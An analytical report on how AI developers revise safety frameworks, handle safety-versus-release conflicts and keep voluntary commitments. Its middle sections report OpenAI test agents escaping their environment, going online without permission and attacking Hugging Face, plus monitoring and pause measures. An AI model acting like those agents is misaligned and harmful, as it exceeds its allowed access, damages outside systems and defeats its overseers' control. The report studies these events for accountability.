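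The public cannot fully check METR's reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. That concern is legitimate, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers now have to trust METR's reading of that evidence instead of Anthropic's.

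External review has therefore given the public more information, some of it embarrassing to the company, but it has not replaced the pause. When METR found the argument in the first report inadequate, the policy did not require Anthropic to change its plans. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decisions.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main rivals adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and both later published versions that took competitors into account. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.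 It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI keeps its requirements until a rival does something that outsiders can observe, while Anthropic has to delay only when the competitive situation is favourable. The condition that OpenAI stay stricter than its rival may not protect much, because OpenAI could remove most of its safeguards and still be more careful than a rival with almost none. The requirement not to increase the overall risk is more demanding, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

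Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption of the framework's procedures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It sets no test for deciding when too few have done so. In September 2025, it strengthened the framework by expanding it to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

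### Learning or erosion?

The table applies the three questions to the main changes. The last column is a judgement, and the evidence for several changes supports more than one answer.

| Change | Direction | Timing | Reason given | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: six months between tests instead of three | Looser | After it missed a deadline by three days | Rushed tests were worse | Learning |
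| Anthropic, October 2024: threshold for AI research | Tighter | Well before a model met it | AI could advance too fast to evaluate | Learning |
| Anthropic, March 2025: no duty to define the next level's tests early | Looser | Two months before ASL-3 began | Abilities do not come in levels | Unclear |
| OpenAI, April 2025: clause on rivals | Looser | Before it had applied its safeguards for high-risk biology | Rivals can change the risk | Expected competition |
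| Anthropic, May 2025: no protection against sophisticated insiders | Looser | The month ASL-3 began | Theft by staff adds little risk | Probably erosion |
| Anthropic, February 2026: end of the unilateral pause | Looser | Before the higher levels applied | Rivals, unclear tests, no government action | Expected competition |
| Anthropic, February 2026: Risk Reports and external review | Tighter | Before a full review was compulsory | More accountability | Learning |
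| Anthropic, May 2026: threshold for new weapons | Mixed | Unclear | A better match to the danger | Probably learning |
| Anthropic, July 2026: narrower threshold for AI research | Looser | Four months before it announced that it had met it | To detect accelerating progress | Unclear |

The rules that companies tightened mostly require more testing, documentation and disclosure, while those they loosened mostly concern security and stopping. One would expect this if companies learn from experience but avoid promises that could make them lose to competitors. Another possible explanation is that companies found reporting easier to specify than safety.

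Timing is the hardest of the three questions for outsiders to answer, because companies know about their unreleased models months before anyone else. A revision that seems early may be a response to a result the company has already seen. On 10 February 2026, for instance, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached one of the thresholds for AI research. It abandoned the unilateral pause two weeks later.

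Evaluators with access to internal records could settle much of this by comparing the date of each revision with when staff first thought a model might cross the threshold. A law binding every frontier developer would provide another test. If Anthropic gave up the pause only because its rivals would not stop, it should accept a duty to pause once they have one too, and Amodei's support for a power to block releases suggests that it might. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, will be the first since Anthropic announced it had met the threshold for automated research. If outside reviewers reject its safety argument, the company will have to delay its models or continue without their support.

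## What companies did when safety and release dates conflicted

Managers can set aside a strict safety framework when a launch is due, or hold back a model that their framework would let them release. Much therefore depends on a company's *safety culture*, or how far staff and managers act on safety concerns when doing so delays a release or loses money. Supporters of voluntary commitments tend to trust this culture because frontier developers employ many people who worry about AI and would object to a dangerous release. Supporters of binding rules expect those people to lose the argument when time is short, because nobody outside the company can overrule its managers. Supervised self-regulation would give worried staff an outside auditor to back them up.

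There are public cases on both sides. Most of them come from OpenAI, and most of those date from a few months in 2026.

### Departures and shorter tests, 2024 to 2025

In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, left the company. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI safely.

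In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its newest models from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true, because a computer can run a thousand standard questions overnight, but a biologist looking for an unexpected way to misuse a model still needs weeks.

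No known accident followed from either episode. The episodes are evidence of what managers prioritized, but they don't show whether a longer test would have found anything.

### Two cautious releases at Anthropic

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Its tests had not shown that the model could give serious help with chemical or biological weapons, but the company could no longer rule this out, and its policy required it to act as if the model could. No incident or government forced the decision, which makes it one of the better pieces of evidence that an if-then commitment can work as intended.

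This case is weaker evidence that safety can take priority over a release date. The model and its safeguards came out on the same day, and there is no public sign that Anthropic delayed the release. That month, Anthropic had also narrowed the list of thieves its security had to stop. The safeguards did have continuing drawbacks, since filters use computing power and sometimes refuse harmless questions from biologists.

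Anthropic gave up more with Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability later persuaded Dario Amodei to ask for binding law. In April 2026 the company offered the model, its most capable, only to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, so supporters of voluntary action can reasonably say that the company did more than it had promised. But outsiders can't count on such decisions, because Anthropic could have made the opposite choice without breaking its word. The decision was easier because Anthropic appeared to be ahead of its rivals in hacking ability, and in the race model, a company with a large lead has more room to be careful. The restricted release may also have helped Anthropic's business by bringing publicity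 and closer ties to large customers.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

Months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not monitoring tests of its newest models well enough to judge how capable the models were or to keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper's reporters saw messages from the exchange. The employees said the company took no extra precautions.

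A Chinese account of the same reporting, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that staff had raised such concerns for months and that OpenAI had either ignored them or acted too slowly. According to employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and Altman was not closely involved. This does not show that either man answered the emails.

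OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Pusateri added that OpenAI was improving its practices but recognised it had to move faster.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports two more warnings, both from the tests themselves, based on OpenAI's own technical account. In late May, an internal team noticed AI agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. On 20 July, 23 days later, OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut them down. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents had left their test environment and hundreds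 had joined the attack. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

The executives' reply to the emails is strong evidence that they put the schedule ahead of safety, because they gave the release date as their reason. The decision on 27 June is harder to classify. Nothing public suggests that the staff on call were thinking about a launch, and they may just have misread the alarm. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

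The executives have a fair defence against the charge that they should have foreseen the attack. A large company receives many warnings, and reporters look for the ones that came true. Other employees may have sent equally worried emails about dangers that never appeared. But this does not explain why the executives answered a question about monitoring with a point about the release date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) also supports part of the employees' concern, stating that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run and other use in which models had access to tools.

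Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, since staff received an alarm in June and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false. They therefore need a reason to continue a test, rather than a reason to stop it as they did in June. This is probably more useful than another monitoring tool, because a tired employee on a night shift no longer has to decide alone that a warning justifies a delay.

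Outside researchers also complained about how OpenAI responded to warnings. In July the security company Hacktron reported a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey first belittled the researchers' efforts, then apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. The report made little progress until one of the foundation's researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to encourage such reports, and because it paid for both, the promise would count as kept on a checklist, even though the researchers had to work hard to get a hearing.

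Five people told Reuters that some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security practices even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Joshua Saxe of the security company Abundant Security thought OpenAI's security was what he would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and put beating competitors ahead of protecting its systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and frequent critic, also blamed OpenAI but did not think its rivals were much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests.

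### The first pause, July and August 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately after the attack. In late July it began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. On 18 August the company's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet new security requirements. OpenAI wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring a model now took about 20% as much computing power as running it.

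During OpenAI's training pause, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause mainly affected future models, and the commercial damage was limited because customers could still buy existing ones.

OpenAI attributed its caution to the attack and to early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the "critical" threshold for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that threshold, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Training stopped in late July, before OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be at the critical level, so the attack explains the pause. The threshold better explains why OpenAI then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to the model.

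Supporters of voluntary commitments can cite those later measures as evidence for their view. OpenAI applied its own policy to an unreleased model while rivals were working on theirs, and no American law required it to stop training. But the company was under unusual scrutiny by then. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it about the attack, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

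### The second pause, September 2026

The new safeguards failed on 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced them, when an agent under test again gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and said it had stopped running its most capable models. Kahn reported that the company promised not to resume training until it had fixed the gap and attacked its own defences to look for others. A review afterwards uncovered earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed.

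OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause had begun by 25 September, so it lasted between 6 and 11 days. OpenAI had barred the test systems from the internet and used teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The agents found flaws the company had not known about, which it fixed before training restarted.

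So OpenAI did use the time for safety work. The pause also shows that a frontier developer can stop its most valuable work without an order from a regulator. But OpenAI risked little of its competitive position. If the leading companies are about three months apart, 11 days is about an eighth of that gap. The two training pauses together lasted at most 25 days, less than the one-month delay that Mark Zuckerberg warned could let foreign models race ahead. How OpenAI would behave if its researchers needed six months is still unknown.

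Both pauses followed an incident, so they are good evidence that OpenAI reacts after an escape but weak evidence that it would stop because an employee predicted one. In the one well-documented case of such a prediction, the executives told staff to keep going.

OpenAI also decided alone when it was safe to continue. After the first pause it was wrong, or at least its safeguards were not good enough for the next model it tested. After the second, it resumed training three weeks before announcing on 23 October that it had done so. The day before that announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the ones affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

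OpenAI restarted training after the second pause without an outside check, so the public has to take the company's word that 11 days were enough. A check would have made the pause much more convincing, and it didn't have to take long, because the evaluators could have tested the repaired systems while OpenAI's own agents were attacking them.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions.

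Beaumont described the decision as a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model at all. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited less than ten weeks for a newer model in the same family.

This is a better example of restraint than either training pause. The company had a finished model and a good occasion to launch it, because its annual developer conference opened the next day. It listened to its own researchers even though no known attack by this model had forced it to.

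OpenAI faced other pressures, though. It had disclosed an escape three days before, and Brockman was due at the White House the next day for the meeting at which six companies signed the Joint Commitment. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions the day before that meeting would have been awkward. Altman had also joined other executives in calling for a slowdown.

Commercial interest partly aligned with safety, because an agent that ignores restrictions to finish a job is also a worse product. A harder test would be a model that does what its customers want but could also help a terrorist.

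### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The case did not involve a release date, but it bears on whether employees can raise concerns without risking their jobs.

OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment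 to safety*, 2026). An internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

The three researchers give a different account. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact during the investigation, says OpenAI told him verbally that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denies ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

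Wang's case is about access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has legitimate reasons to protect its secrets, and an employee can care about safety and still break a rule. But several of the disputed acts involved contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI had asked some of these employees to maintain. The letter describes policies that the company was still developing during the investigation. If that is accurate, even a dismissal in good faith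 could make other employees think that talking to evaluators is dangerous.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its promise of lasting access for evaluators, and not to make its models harder to monitor. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. It could easily demonstrate that commitment by setting clear rules for staff who work with outside organisations.

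Some employees at frontier developers still speak out. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition for slower AI development that followed the Hugging Face attack. The attack also contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who then warned publicly about AI. But signing a petition with more than a thousand others is safer than being the one person who tells a manager that a particular model is not ready.

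### Why public cases are a biased sample

The table lists the decisions in 2025 and 2026 that bear most directly on whether safety or speed came first.

| Decision | Who made it | Main pressure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic | Its own policy | Release on the same day |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Its judgement of the hacking risk | Only selected organisations got access |
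| No extra monitoring after staff warnings, months before July 2026 | OpenAI executives | The release date | Tests continued, and the Hugging Face attack came later |
| No halt after the alarm of 27 June 2026 | OpenAI staff on call | Unclear | The attack, about three weeks later |
| First training pause, from late July 2026 | OpenAI | A public incident | Two weeks without some training, and new safeguards |
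| Second training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | Another escape | Training resumed on 1 October |
| No release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September 2026 | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | Recent incidents and a White House meeting | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

The number of rows would be a poor measure of safety culture, because decisions become public for different reasons. A company announces a cautious decision when the announcement helps its reputation or when customers would notice the delay. It rarely announces that it went ahead despite a warning. Such decisions usually become public only if something goes wrong and employees talk to reporters. Small delays and risky tests that end well may never become public.

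The distortion can be large. Suppose a company faces 100 conflicts between safety and speed, and puts safety first in 40 of them. If the public learns of half of those 40 cases and a tenth of the other 60, it hears of 20 and 6, and the company seems to put safety first 77% of the time. If the public instead learns of a tenth of the 40 and half of the 60, it hears of 4 and 30, and the figure falls to 12%, even though the company's behaviour is the same.

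OpenAI's models account for the largest number of known incidents, which probably reflects real weaknesses. But the Hugging Face attack also led reporters, outside researchers and OpenAI itself to search for more incidents, and companies that receive less scrutiny can look safer than they are. Even OpenAI's list may be incomplete. Transluce, an AI research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not answered questions about it when Kahn wrote.

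Comparing one company's decisions over time avoids some of these difficulties. Before July, OpenAI's executives would not slow down tests to improve monitoring. After the attack, the company accepted a two-week pause and a large permanent bill for computing power, partly to improve monitoring. Its staff had made the basic argument months earlier, but now the harm was public and, by 7 August, a new model looked more dangerous. Anthropic's two decisions show that a company does not always need an incident to act, but Anthropic did not visibly miss an announced launch date in either case.

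Settling the disagreement would require a list of all the conflicts, not just the famous ones. The evaluators to whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised lasting access could compile it. For each serious safety objection, they could record when an employee raised it, who made the decision, how many days the release moved, if at all, and whether there had already been an incident. They could publish the totals without revealing anything about unreleased models.

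The case for relying on companies' safety culture becomes much stronger if they often delay profitable releases because of a warning alone. If nearly all the delays come after an incident, somebody outside the company needs the power to act on a warning. The evaluators would also have to interview employees in private, because a company whose staff are afraid to object would have very few objections on record and would look safer than other companies.

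## How fully companies keep their promises

A company can break a promise without changing its wording. People who want voluntary commitments to come before law expect companies to keep most of their promises, because breaking them in public is embarrassing. People who want binding rules expect companies to do what is cheap or good for business and neglect the rest. Supporters of supervised self-regulation expect companies to comply well only where an outsider checks.

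### The White House commitments, item by item

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared the eight White House commitments with what the 16 signatories had published about themselves. They used the wording of the pledge to turn the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and judged each company on all of them, making 480 judgements. They counted only the companies' own documents, collected by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports, so each company had some control over its score.

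Two of the researchers scored every item independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 76%, and the whole team then settled the other 117. Many of the disagreements arose because the pledge does not specify what would count as keeping it.

A *compliance score* is the share of promised actions for which evaluators find evidence. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, with 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple had the lowest, 13%, with four of the 30, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues report an average of 54% in the published conference paper and 52% in the abstract of a longer version.

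Anthropic scored 0 for limiting access to model weights to staff who need it. The researchers searched Anthropic's documents and found that its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned tools for managing access, but did not specifically say that the company restricted access to the weights. Anthropic probably does restrict access to some extent, but the researchers could not give it a point for something it had not written down. It scored 1 for the way it secures its weights and 1 for a programme to detect insider threats, so its score for the whole commitment was two out of three, or 67%.

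The longer version of the paper breaks the scores down by commitment:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs of AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reports on new models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
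| Security of model weights | 17% |

Both versions give 17% as the headline average for weight security, with 11 companies at zero. Those 11 include Palantir, but the detailed table in the longer version gives Palantir full marks. If the table is right, the average is 23% and ten companies are at zero. Either way, companies scored lower on weight security than on any other commitment. This is serious because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Companies have a good reason to say little about their security, but at least one company met each of the three indicators, so it must be possible to disclose something useful without helping thieves.

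The 92% score for watermarks is too high because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks by default. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators, its overall score would be 20 out of 26, or 77%, instead of 80%. The seven companies that do make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 42.5%. The later group had two months less to act, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, since both groups had at least 15 months. They think the commitments suited the first group's business better. Several of the later signatories, such as Salesforce and Adobe, are not frontier developers, so a promise to protect the weights of powerful models has little relevance to them. The six members of the Frontier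 Model Forum, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 39%. The 74% figure is a better measure of how frontier developers behave than the overall average.

### Why a high score may not mean the promise worked

A compliance score can be too low because undisclosed compliance counts as zero. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have fully kept the other seven without disclosing it.

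A company's score can also be too high, because it gets the same point on a yes-or-no indicator for a weak measure as for a thorough one. In mid-2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the bug bounty programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the publication that even a programme with many exclusions arguably complied, because the commitment's wording was so vague. Wang and colleagues gave all three companies the point for including AI in their bounty programmes. They also gave Meta a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, though they noted that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

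Even accurate scores would not measure a commitment's *counterfactual effect*, which is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without the commitment. Suppose one company already followed 24 of the 30 practices when it signed and now follows 25, while another has gone from 3 to 12. The first company's compliance score is 83% and the second's is 40%, but the pledge can have added at most one practice at the first and nine at the second. If a pledge consists of what the best companies already do, those companies will score very well without changing much.

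Companies earned some of the White House points for things they would have done anyway. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since companies advertise their products to attract customers. OpenAI had also published a long safety report on GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed the commitments.

The pledge may have done more for cooperation with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic got a point for agreeing in 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. They had already pledged to work towards sharing information with governments. But the institute did not exist when they signed the pledge, and they might have agreed to its request without the pledge.

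Wang and colleagues want signatories to publish regular reports on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether the commitments changed anything. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its actions alongside its promises. Such reports would fix much of the disclosure problem, but they would be poor evidence that the commitments changed what companies did, because a company that wants credit for keeping a promise has an incentive to present an old practice as a new one.

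### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check. Sixteen companies originally made the commitments, and the number had grown to 20 by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a version from soon after the deadline, lists twelve companies with a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (only a draft). IBM had summarised its existing rules without addressing severe risks as such, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing similar.

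METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated in December, ten months after the deadline, lists the same twelve companies with published frameworks, or 60% of the signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but that most of the companies without one were not Chinese.

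METR's current page no longer gives a count. But Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies. Mistral may have a framework that only regulators can read, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice, under which companies submit one to the EU's AI Office. But it promised in Seoul to publish its framework.

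These dates are some of the best evidence that a voluntary commitment changed something. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit. The other nine companies published theirs between the summit and the first weeks or months after the deadline, and METR's list then stopped growing. If frameworks had been spreading through the industry regardless of the deadline, one would expect a few more to appear later in 2025, especially as Europe and California were by then writing them into their rules. The deadline probably influenced at least some of the nine. It could not have prompted the three earlier frameworks, and it did not work for the eight companies that missed it.

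### What the frameworks commit companies to

The core of the Seoul promise was to set thresholds and stop when they were reached. METR's December 2025 review of twelve published frameworks found that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By this measure, 30% of the signatories had put the core of the promise in writing. The Future of Life Institute found that four of these six companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

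Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original signatories had not fully kept the promise. Its examples included Meta and xAI, although both had published something.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the same twelve frameworks in more detail. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score how far each company had committed itself to each practice. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

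These percentages don't measure compliance, since no company promised in Seoul to manage risk like a nuclear operator. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It is fairer to compare companies with their competitors. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could do far better without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audits.

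Vague wording in the frameworks makes compliance hard to check. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise to pause, but a company that says it "may consider" pausing keeps its word whatever it does, so a high compliance score would be meaningless. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a model had exceeded the accepted level of risk.

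### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Index, published in July 2026, covers much more than promises. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. They used public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the areas, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

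| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Average, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
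| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's average was 0.02 below a C+, and one slightly more generous reviewer could have raised it to a C+. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to explain this way.

Seven of the nine companies signed the Seoul commitments, all but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The signatories scored higher on average, but one of them, Mistral, finished behind both non-signatories. Signing is therefore a poor guide to how companies at the bottom of the list rank. The signatories' average may be higher only because careful companies are more willing to sign, a problem researchers know well from voluntary programmes in other industries.

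The Index also lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress two years after the Seoul summit. Anthropic's rating comes from its own survey answer. OpenAI's survey answers showed that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI full marks for sharing information, because it belonged to the relevant forums and had an agreement with the US government. Both findings can be correct, since the White House indicators did not cover whether a company had to report serious incidents.

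The institute is a campaigning organisation, and this affects the Index. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably reject that call and still keep every safety promise it has made.

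A more serious limitation is that a company can have one of the best sets of published safety practices in the industry and still run a dangerous test badly. The institute judged that OpenAI led the industry in risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with outside testers. Less than seven weeks after the cut-off for evidence, OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face. The failures at OpenAI were in areas the institute had warned it could not assess well. It had said that it could not verify what companies told it, that companies rarely disclose enough about their security to judge it, and that its method may undervalue safety culture.

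### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Companies promised the White House to publish a safety report on every significant new model. Outsiders can check this promise by comparing each model's release date with its report's publication date. A report is most useful if it comes out by the model's release day, while customers and officials can still act on it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published a safety report. Google published a six-page document about three weeks after the release, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome". According to PauseAI, a campaign group, Google added on 28 April that outsiders had tested the model but did not name them. PauseAI argued that Google had broken the Seoul commitments by not saying whether any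 government was involved. That August a group of British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust", Fortune reported.

Google's best defence is that it had called the release a preview. But the public could use the model, and if labelling a product a preview were enough to postpone its report, a company could postpone it indefinitely. The case also shows that a compliance score can quickly go out of date. Wang and colleagues had given Google six of the seven points for public reporting, based on documents from before the end of 2024.

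OpenAI also relied on a definition. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, explaining that the model was not a frontier model. This may well have been true, and the pledge did not cover minor models, but OpenAI, which would have to write the report, also decides which models count as frontier models.

xAI did even less. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, it had not published any safety tests for that model or its predecessors, Fortune found. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but in Seoul it had promised to be open about its models' risks. It did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a report existed or would follow.

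The cases critics raised in 2026 were less about missing reports than about what reports contained and whether companies followed their own frameworks. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had placed in its "high" category for hacking ability. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and lists the release as a case of evading the rules. In April, gentic.news relayed an allegation that Anthropic had skipped a discussion of risk that its policy requires when it publicly deploys a much more capable model. This charge is weaker because the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had only a restricted release, and it is doubtful that this counts as public deployment.

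*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic published a safety report but disclosed less than before. The company had stopped giving certain details about contaminated training data. It had also added a safeguard that makes the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. The analysis found comparable steps backward in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5. All of these models would still get credit on a checklist for having a safety report.

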